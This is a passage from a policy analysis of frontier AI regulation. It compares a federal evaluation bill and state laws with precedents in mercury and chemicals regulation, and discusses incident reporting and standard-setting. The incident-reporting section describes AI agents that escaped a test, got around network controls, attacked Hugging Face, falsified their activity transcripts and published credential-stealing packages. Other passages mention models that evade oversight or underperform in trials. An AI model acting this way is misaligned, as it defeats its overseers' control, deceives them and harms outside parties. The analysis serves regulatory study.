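- the interface or other software through which it runs
- details of its architecture and training

A developer that refuses may not release the system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. After its mercury study, EPA had to send special data orders to get figures for each plant. The Energy Department could demand data from the start.

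The release ban applies only to developers that don't cooperate, so a developer that took part and supplied what the Secretary requested could legally release a model that did badly on every test. The bill is therefore mostly process regulation, in Casper and colleagues' sense, though with an unusually heavy penalty.

MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, supports the bill in its assessment, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), but criticizes it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to begin training a covered system, so the Secretary could probably ask for information at that stage, but the company would not have to volunteer it.

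Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If the department used its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have nine months to test the models and write the plan. The plan must recommend standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor computing power, and assess whether the tested systems could escape human oversight. The program must also develop options for managing superintelligence, which may include nationalization. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

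### What would make Congress act on the plan

The bill does not require Congress to vote on the plan, hold a hearing or reply to it. The mercury law, by contrast, required EPA to regulate if the answer was yes.

| Law | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 112(n)(1)(A) | EPA must regulate the plants | The plants stay outside section 112 | No default applies |
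| Sample Act, clause 1 | The Institute must write a standard | The Office looks again within two years | No default applies |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Congress receives a plan | Congress receives a plan | No default applies |

In its assessment, MIRI expects the plan to create "the necessary impetus" for Congress to act. A public report full of alarming test results could help, and the yearly updates would give supporters about six more chances to use one. But the mercury case offers little encouragement. EPA sent its report to Congress in February 1998, and Congress responded by having the agency pay for another study, the academy's review. Regulation followed because the 1990 law had already given EPA the duty and the power to regulate.

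Congress cannot bind a later Congress to pass a law, but it can decide in advance what happens if that Congress does nothing. Under the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990, an independent commission listed military bases to close. Once the president had approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against them within 45 days, so members who opposed the closures had to assemble a majority to stop them. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the members who want Congress to act are the ones who need a majority. If Congress does nothing, the definition stays at 10^26 operations, the plan has no legal effect and the program expires.

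A milder version would attach one fixed duty to the plan. For example, the bill could ban the release of any model that fails the department's tests for loss of control, with the ban taking effect 18 months after the plan arrives unless Congress has passed something else by then. Developers would then want Congress to act too. The clause would need a much better definition of loss of control and would make the bill harder to pass.

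Some critics think the bill already goes too far. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that it provides no new money and gives the department no power to regulate, but calls the compulsory disclosure "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. This is the opposite of the worry that Congress will ignore the plan. The mercury case does not support such certainty, since EPA had data powers and an explicit duty and still spent years trying to avoid using section 112. The lack of money is a more immediate problem, because a department with no extra staff might receive the weights of the world's most capable models and be unable to test them properly within nine months.

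The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not received a floor vote by mid-September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote, citing recent cases of groups of AI agents hacking into public websites and systems. The Speaker of the House had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Like other pending bills, it lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

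### Whether studies only postpone decisions

A legislature under pressure to act can order a study, take credit for it and leave the hard vote to somebody else. A rough comparison from the mercury case gives this suspicion some support. EPA regulated waste incinerators, another large source of mercury, during the 1990s without a similar study and finding. According to EPA's notice, their emissions had been declining substantially for a decade by 2000, largely because of those rules. Emissions from power plants had hardly changed. If controls could have removed 90% of the 43 tons that the plants emitted in 1999, each further year of delay meant about 39 tons of avoidable emissions.

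The comparison is imperfect because incinerators may have been easier to clean up and the electricity industry was a powerful opponent. In 1990 the realistic alternative to a study may have been a permanent exemption for power plants, in which case the study brought regulation closer.

Defenders of study mandates reply that delay comes from badly written mandates. They argue that a study commits the legislature to a decision in advance if the body conducting it can demand data and the law fixes what follows from its answer. This is only partly right about mercury. EPA could demand data, and the law said it "shall regulate", yet it still took 21 years. Those words did eventually lead to the listing, and the court would not let EPA undo the listing simply by changing its mind. Most of the delay came from the step between the study and the duty to regulate, where the law set no deadline for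 the finding and did not define "appropriate".

Clause 1 of the Sample Act sets a deadline for the finding, but it leaves "warrants regulation" undefined and has no default. A tighter version might read:

> 1. By the end of Year 1 the Office shall run a trial in which amateurs plan an attack on a simulated power grid, half of them with a frontier model and half with only a search engine. If the group with the model succeeds at least twice as often, or if the Office has not published a result by then, the Institute shall write the standard described in clause 3. The Office shall not consider cost.

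This version leaves officials much less to argue about, and a new government could not easily reverse the answer without running a new trial. The answer could also be wrong, because "twice as often" is an arbitrary threshold and a small trial could miss a real effect. A developer could also make its model appear weak during the trial, as Leicht warned about test scores. An official with discretion could correct for these problems, but could also use it to avoid an unwelcome answer.

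A false alarm would be the easier mistake to correct. If the Institute took its full twelve months, clause 4 would not stop a release until 18 months after the trial. The Office could repeat the trial in that time, provided the Act let it withdraw the first result.

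## Making companies produce and report evidence

The trial in the tighter version of clause 1 can't begin until somebody gives the Office a model to test. Developers hold the weights, the training records, the logs of what their models did inside the company, and test results that no outsider has seen. An agency can run its own tests on released models, but it learns little that way about models a company uses only internally. It may also hear about an accident from the victim, or not at all.

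Companies have little reason to volunteer this evidence, so a law that depends on it has to make them produce it. The law can do that in several ways.

### Who has to act first

A disclosure rule makes a company publish or hand over what it already has, as clause 2 of the Sample Act does. A duty to report incidents applies after something has gone wrong. A testing order from an agency requires a company to create new data. A "no data, no market" rule forbids a company from selling its product until it has supplied the data the law specifies.

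These rules differ most when nobody has tested the product.

| Rule | What the company must supply | If nobody has tested the product |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Results and documents it already has | It has little to disclose and goes on selling |
| Incident report | An account of a specified event | It goes on selling, and reports if the event happens and it notices |
| Testing order | New data that the agency asks for | It goes on selling at least until the agency acts |
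| No data, no market | A fixed set of data | It cannot sell |

Under clause 2, a developer that has never tested whether its model helps amateurs attack a power grid has nothing to send the Office. The Office would therefore get most of its evidence from careful developers and know least about careless ones.

Chemicals law allows a fairly direct comparison, because the United States relied on testing orders and the European Union relied on a "no data, no market" rule for much the same industry.

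### Testing orders under the Toxic Substances Control Act

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, American companies were already selling tens of thousands of chemicals, most of them with little public safety data. The act let these chemicals stay on the market. Section 4 let EPA order tests, but only after it found that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. EPA also had to find either that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies made it in substantial quantities and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. It then had to write a rule, take public comments and be ready to defend the rule in court.

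Under the first route, EPA needed some evidence that a chemical was dangerous before it could order tests to find out whether it was. A federal appeals court eased this requirement a little in 1988, when it held that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting a risk, but EPA still had to assemble that basis for each chemical.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that by 2005 EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979. A single testing rule could take two to ten years.

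Under a separate process for new chemicals, a company had to notify EPA 90 days before it started production and include whatever safety data it had, but the act did not require it to have any. Only about 15% of the notices contained health or safety test results. For the rest, EPA's scientists estimated toxicity mainly by comparing the chemical's structure with those of chemicals they knew more about. If EPA did nothing within the 90 days, the company could start production.

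In 1998, EPA reviewed nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts. It found no public basic toxicity data for 43% of them and a full basic set for only 7%. EPA then invited companies to fill the gaps voluntarily, and they sponsored more than 2,000 chemicals. This program probably produced more basic data than two decades of testing rules had, though the companies chose which chemicals to sponsor.

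The act also included a requirement similar to today's AI incident reporting. Under section 8(e), a company that obtained information suggesting a "substantial risk" had to tell EPA immediately. Many companies did not, and when EPA offered capped fines in 1991 to those that searched their own files, they found thousands of studies and reports they had not submitted. In one especially serious case, DuPont had evidence in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. EPA learned of this about twenty years later from a lawyer who was suing the company. DuPont paid a civil penalty of $10.25 million in 2005 without admitting liability.

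Congress rewrote much of the act in 2016. EPA can now order tests without issuing a rule or first finding a risk when it needs the data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one. It must explain why it needs the data. A company must also now wait for EPA to decide on a new chemical's risk before starting production, whereas previously it could start if EPA did not act. Congress still did not require companies to submit a minimum set of data with each notice.

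The new power has been useful but slow. In January 2021 EPA ordered tests on nine chemicals it was evaluating. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out a later order for a test on birds because EPA had not adequately supported the need for the test. EPA can order testing much more easily now that it no longer has to make a finding of risk first, but it still has to justify its orders and proceed a few chemicals at a time.

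### "No data, no market" under REACH

The European Union's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which took effect in 2007, moved the burden of producing safety data to companies. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply a file of safety data. An article titled "No data, no market" forbids sales without registration.

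Thousands of untested chemicals were already on sale, and laboratories could not have tested them all at once, so the regulation set three deadlines for companies to register them. The first deadline covered the chemicals companies sold in the largest amounts and those already known to be especially hazardous.

| Deadline | Amount per company per year | Hazardous substances brought forward |
|---|---|---|
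| 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more | Those that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, from 1 tonne; those very toxic to aquatic life, from 100 tonnes |
| 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | – |
| 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes | – |

The required data also increase with tonnage. The smallest registrations need basic physical data and, in many cases, a few simple toxicity tests. The largest can require long animal studies, which a company must propose to ECHA before running them. Companies that sell the same substance are supposed to share data so that they don't repeat animal tests.

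By the 2018 deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances, far more than EPA's 200, but registering a substance is much easier than testing it. A company could fill a gap with old studies, results from a similar chemical, or an argument that it did not need the test. These methods are legitimate when companies use them well, but ECHA could not check most of the files before the chemicals went on sale. In the early years, a computer did much of the checking, mainly to confirm that companies had filled in the required fields.

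The regulation required ECHA to examine at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band more closely. Most of the files it examined lacked important data. ECHA picked files that looked weak, so this overstates the problem, but German federal agencies that screened the files for the highest-volume chemicals also found many that fell short. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum to 20%. A company whose file failed could usually keep selling the chemical while it argued with ECHA or carried out the missing tests, which sometimes took years.

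REACH thus avoided EPA's problem of getting any data at all from companies, but regulators then had to work out which files to trust. Its record still seems clearly better than EPA's, because ECHA can pick out a weak file and demand the missing test, whereas EPA before 2016 often had no file to examine. Checking should also be more manageable for frontier AI, since there are only a handful of developers. But there is not yet an AI equivalent of REACH's lists of required tests. A "no data, no market" rule for AI would have to either name tests that experts do not agree on or accept whatever tests each company picks.

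### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three state laws on frontier AI rely mostly on disclosure and incident reports. None explicitly gives an agency the power to order a particular test.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became the model for the other two. New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that exceeded a computing threshold and had cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

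Dunne (2026) suggests that the three states designed their measures as a set, with California providing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. Whole paragraphs of the measures are identical, which supports this reading.

All three acts use the Sample Act's two tiers and its thresholds for computing and revenue. They cover a company once it begins training a frontier model, and its affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. Large developers must follow the frontier AI framework they publish, and must announce any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the risk that a model the company uses internally will evade oversight.

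Every frontier developer must publish a short report before or when it releases a new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

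| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
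| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| First yearly state report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

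The acts leave the content of the framework almost entirely to the company. A California State Assembly committee analysis said that S.B. 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and calls for developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that tested its models very little could apparently comply by admitting this. It could not lie about its testing, because all three acts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies also have a reason to keep their promises vague, because breaking their own framework is a violation. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* discourages vagueness slightly by requiring a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while the other two acts require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

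The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. In all three acts, these fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers that train frontier models must also publish release reports and report incidents, but the penalty sections do not mention them.

The closest thing to a "no data, no market" rule is a registration requirement in New York and Illinois. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but nothing about what the model can do. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, compared with a minimum of $1 million a day in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

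Illinois went furthest in requiring outside checks. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the company has published, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. According to CSIS, a duty to use third-party evaluators was added to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed before the final vote, and New York removed a similar duty after fierce opposition.

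The audit assesses compliance rather than adequacy. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially met the requirements on frameworks and release reports, and examines its internal controls. The duty to report incidents is in another section of the act, so the auditor checks it only indirectly, through the commitments the company makes about incidents in its framework.

The three acts also order modest studies, though none of the legislatures has to respond to them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could verify this. The emergency office must report each year on incidents, with names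 removed, and the Attorney General on whistleblower reports. A separate report on a public computing cluster is due by 1 January 2027 if the legislature has provided the money. New York and Illinois each require a single yearly report instead, which can recommend changes to any part of the act.

New York also authorized its office to write rules implementing the act and to consider further reporting duties, such as information after an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts this rulemaking authority with California's reliance on recommendations to the legislature. Of the three states' reporting rules, New York's may therefore be the easiest to fix. Section 111 of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would impose similar duties on frontier companies, according to LawAI.

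### The first eleven months of S.B. 53

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the yearly framework reviews, quarterly summaries of internal risks and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". Companies' frameworks and release reports are public, but the quarterly summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. As of early December 2026, the first yearly report on incidents had not been published. It will contain only combined figures, from which the state has removed anything that could identify a company's secrets.

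The clearest result of California's act so far is that New York and Illinois have imitated it. This is evidence that other legislatures find its approach acceptable, but it is little evidence of whether the approach works. The law is also only part of the reason developers publish frameworks. The California legislature noted in the act that the major developers had already been publishing them voluntarily, though not consistently enough.

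*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report from November, treats the law as an experiment in which major choices are still open, including which companies the state should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The report supports the overall design, in which companies choose and disclose their safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It also concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

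That last concern had become concrete in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of which took part in the attack. It adds that the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, and that some falsified the transcripts of their activity. It is hard to think of an event that a law on frontier AI should more clearly require companies to report.

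S.B. 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident," and three of them require actual harm. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury, which nobody has reported in this case. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control that causes death or injury, so losing control of 1,200 agents is not enough by itself.

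Only the remaining definition could plausibly apply. It covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The false transcripts look like deception. But the agents were in an evaluation when the incident began, and lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had designed it to elicit this behavior. The episode would also have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to decide whether it did.

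Another obstacle is that S.B. 53 covers only incidents that involve a frontier model. LawAI points out that public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible had passed the computing threshold.

New York and Illinois copied California's four definitions of an incident almost word for word. Their 72-hour deadline is therefore less of an improvement on California's 15 days than it seems, since neither period starts unless the event counts as an incident. The shorter deadline helps with incidents that plainly qualify, and the "reasonable belief" test makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by prolonging its internal investigation.

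California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend amendments, including a new definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents like this one.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the European Commission's AI Office, which might suggest that the EU has the better rule. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Unfortunately, the act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI *systems*, meaning products built for a particular use, before the EU added rules for the underlying *models*. An incident is serious under this definition if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

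- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

As LawAI explains, harm to property is the only kind of reportable harm that plausibly covers the Hugging Face breach, and lawyers tend to read "property" here as physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, because its agents broke into computers without physically damaging them.

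The Commission takes a broader view. Its guidelines include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. Self-exfiltration is an act by the model itself, so the guidelines seem to cover attacks by a model as well as on one. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, contains a similar duty to report. Neither document binds a court, but together they are the best guide to what the Commission will enforce.

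The second dispute is about which models the act covers. It generally applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. However, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the act, and that a report omitting the main model involved would hardly contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. This argument is persuasive, but the same attack might have fallen outside the duty if OpenAI had used only internal models.

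Two other incidents came to light later. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach. The company may have believed in good faith that it had no duty to report either incident. That is a reason to worry about the rule, because a company that wants to report as little as possible could read it the same way.

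LawAI recommends that the AI Office state clearly that attacks by models count, and that it cover internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. It also suggests rewarding companies that report. Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the EU could go further by protecting those who report from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. This would encourage reporting, but it would be a mistake to protect developers from sanctions for reckless conduct.

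Its main recommendation for California is to define incidents by events anyone can observe. A developer would report unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or damage to critical infrastructure, even if nobody was hurt. The emergency office could add categories by regulation. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold.

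This would probably have settled the Hugging Face case within minutes, but it would also produce more reports. Models under test try to get around controls fairly often, and an office that received a report of every minor attempt might miss a serious one. Some rule about severity seems unavoidable, but it could be based on facts, such as whether the model reached a computer outside the company.

A second, weaker proposal would require developers to report near misses and anything else they consider material. As LawAI argues, tying the duty to the developer's own opinion avoids legal uncertainty, but it also makes the duty very hard to enforce against a developer that claims not to be worried.

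### Whether self-reported evidence is enough

Critics sometimes underrate the case for basing later duties on what companies report. Developers have the expertise and access needed to produce the evidence. Their published frameworks let outsiders compare companies, and false statements can lead to fines. Waiting until a government can generate all the evidence itself would take years.

Companies' reports are also quite credible when they contain bad news. A developer has little to gain from falsely telling the state that its model broke into another company's systems. If five developers reported such attacks in one year, a legislature would hardly need an independent study before requiring better containment. The DuPont evidence would have been just as useful to EPA in 1981 if EPA had received it.

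Good news and silence are much harder to interpret. In the two-year illustration, the committee put the probability of a real danger at *p* = 0.15, and a year under the duty was worth its cost if that probability was above one in nine, or about 11%. Suppose a real danger would cause four reportable events in a year and an unreal one would cause none. Each event independently has a probability *q* of reaching the Office. If the Office hears nothing all year, the probability that the danger is real becomes

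*p*(1 − *q*)⁴ / [*p*(1 − *q*)⁴ + (1 − *p*)].

This is about 1% if *q* = 0.5, so the committee can safely do without the duty, but 12.6% if *q* = 0.05, so the committee should still impose it. The Office receives no reports in either case, so it has to estimate *q* from some other source. The calculation also overstates the reliability of self-reporting, because the events are not independent. If one company's lawyers decide that a certain kind of event doesn't count, the Office will miss all of that company's events of that kind.

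After 2026, assuming that *q* is high would be rash. Of the three OpenAI incidents, the company reported one to the AI Office, did not report another, and has not said what it did about the third. Three cases from one company are far too few to estimate *q*, and they include only incidents that became public. But the chemical companies' thousands of missing reports also suggest that *q* may not be high.

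A company can also keep its reports accurate but uninformative by doing few risk assessments. California's quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that assesses less has less to summarize. LawAI proposes replacing them with regular risk reports on fixed subjects, which developers would have to write whether or not they had planned an assessment. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. These changes borrow the useful part of REACH, which is that the questions a company has to answer are set by law.

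Experience with REACH suggests that even when the questions are fixed, somebody still needs to check the answers. The two accounts of S.B. 53 differ on how far it provides for such checks. *Trust but Verify* describes a system that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". LawAI finds that a company's first report can be as brief as a date, a reason and a short description, that follow-up reports are optional, and that nothing in the act lets the emergency office require a technical investigation. California's justice department has general powers to investigate, but the act itself relies much more on trust than on verification. LawAI proposes letting the emergency office compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts to examine the systems involved, and make developers preserve evidence for five years.

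Information also has to reach the people who can use it. California may pass incident reports to the federal government and its own agencies, but the act does not let it warn other developers with the same weakness, and only arguably lets it tell other states. The EU can share some of what it learns with American regulators. For now, the EU might give a state official the fullest account of an attack by an American company's model on another company.

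Whistleblowers can partly check what companies report, and California and Illinois protect them. The protection covers employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, who can go to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. These employees are the most likely to know about a suppressed report, but an engineer on another team who sees the logs has to rely on general whistleblower law.

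Evidence used to decide on a later duty needs more checking if it would relax the rules than if it would tighten them. Under the Sample Act, the Office could reasonably let a developer's own report of a dangerous test result start the Institute's twelve months. But it should not decide that the risk does not warrant regulation just because a year passes without such reports. The Office would need its own trial to decide that, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have to give the Office a model to test.

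## Writing standards when nobody knows the safe level

If the Office's trial shows that a frontier model helps amateurs attack a power grid, Clause 3 of the Sample Act gives the Institute twelve months to write a technical standard. The clause does not specify how strict the standard should be.

The Institute could first decide how much risk the public should tolerate, then work backwards to the safeguards that keep the risk below that level. Aviation regulators do this when they expect a catastrophic failure in a large passenger aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They can use such a number because engineers have decades of data on how often parts fail.

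The Institute could instead find out which developers guard against the risk best and make the others match them. It would not need to know what level of risk is safe. The United States tried the harm-based method for toxic air pollution for twenty years before Congress switched to standards based on best practice.

### From health limits to the best performers

The 1970 Clean Air Act required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one to a level that gave the public an "ample margin of safety". For many carcinogens, scientists could not identify a risk-free dose. A strict reading of the law therefore seemed to require zero emissions, which would have closed whole industries. Listing a pollutant also started a short deadline for regulating it, so by 1990 EPA had listed only eight and set standards for seven.

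EPA did try to use best practice under the old law. In 1976 it limited vinyl chloride, an ingredient of PVC plastic, largely according to what available equipment could achieve. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA must first decide what level of risk was acceptable, without considering cost. It could then consider cost when setting the extra margin of safety. EPA first put a number on acceptable risk in a 1989 rule on benzene, 19 years after the law passed. It would ordinarily accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person.

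In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants in the statute and told EPA to regulate one industry at a time. In an industry with at least 30 plants, the limit for existing plants had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. A new plant had to match the best similar plant. EPA could set stricter limits after considering cost, but not weaker ones.

In an invented industry with 50 plants, the best 12% are six plants, which emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 kilograms of a pollutant per tonne of product. Their average is 3, so every existing plant must emit no more than 3, usually within three years, and a new plant must emit no more than 2. Setting these limits does not require knowing whether 3 kilograms is safe.

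By 2004, about four years late, EPA had issued 96 standards covering 174 categories of industry. In a 2014 report to Congress, it estimated that controls on factories and other stationary sources were preventing about 1.5 million tons of toxic emissions a year compared with 1990. Plant closures and other rules contributed to the decline, but the contrast with the first twenty years, when EPA regulated only seven pollutants, is still large.

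The best plants in an industry may still be dangerous, so Congress brought the health test back as a second step. Within eight years of setting a standard, EPA must assess the risk that remains and tighten the limits if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety. By then it has emissions data from plants that already use good controls, which makes the health question easier to answer.

The second step can also fail. Plants that sterilize medical equipment use ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. EPA set a best-practice standard for them in 1994 and left it unchanged after reviewing the remaining risk in 2006. In 2016 it concluded that the gas was far more potent than it had thought. When it tightened the limits in 2024, it estimated that people living near some plants had faced more than ten times the risk it normally accepts. In 2025 the president exempted dozens of the plants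 from the new limits for two years.

### Whether the method would work for AI

EPA could rank factories because it could measure their stack emissions, but an AI regulator has no equally good measure of safety. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models as immature, and find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The Institute could count how many tests a developer runs or how many dangerous requests its safeguards block, but the developer with the best count might not have the safest model.

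The small number of companies is also a problem. For industries with fewer than 30 plants, the 1990 law sets the floor at the average of the best five. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier developers, so the same rule would average all of them. If their safeguards blocked 99%, 97%, 95%, 90% and 69% of dangerous requests, the floor would be 90%, and a developer could lawfully let one in ten through.

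The rule for new plants, which is based only on the best performer, would suit AI better. Clause 3 could require every large developer to match the strictest safeguard that any of them already uses against attacks on the grid, and the Office could assess the remaining risk in its review every two years. Developers might object that safeguards from different companies don't always work together. Factory owners made the same complaint when EPA combined the best results of several plants into a set of limits that no single plant had met.

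A best-practice floor is a reasonable start when the alternative is no standard. It is much less reassuring for a harm that could kill thousands of people at once, because a review of the remaining risk helps only if it happens before the disaster.

### Developers' frameworks and the European Code

Most AI standards so far are the developers' own frameworks. Companies can revise these quickly, which helps in a young field. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. But companies can also use revisions to loosen their commitments. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. The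 three state laws do not prevent it either, since a developer can still change its framework.

The European Union has gone further towards a common standard. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents. It does not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups took part.

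A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a framework covering four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must define in advance the level of risk it would accept, leave a margin for error, and not go ahead with a model whose risks exceed that level. The company chooses the level and must justify it to the Commission's AI Office. The Code does not set one safe level for everyone, but it does require state-of-the-art testing methods.

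Companies can take wording for such a document from a public-domain template by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The template has headings for risk acceptance, outside assessors and the qualifications of evaluation teams.

A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with Article 55. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, still has the same duties and must convince the Commission that it meets them in some other adequate way. For most companies, signing is probably easier.

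A harmonised standard would have more force. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write one, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators must assume that it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The standards bodies are late with their AI standards, so for now developers of general-purpose models rely on the Code.

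### Voluntary reviews in the United States

The closest American counterpart to the AI Office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, by November 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it develops guidelines, helps industry write voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with developers. It cannot compel a company to submit a model.

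President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber defence agency 60 days to create classified tests of models' cyberattack abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary review. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how a developer can submit an unreleased model up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

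The agencies finished the review framework in August, but the White House planned to show it only to participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them and a detailed cyber test could help attackers. But those reasons don't justify keeping the whole procedure secret, which prevents outsiders from criticising the standard and companies outside the process from preparing for it.

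The reviews may also be less voluntary than they appear in the order. ARI sees a de facto licensing scheme in the June restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos-class models and a request that OpenAI temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. If ARI is right, developers face the main burden of licensing without published criteria or a clear way to appeal.

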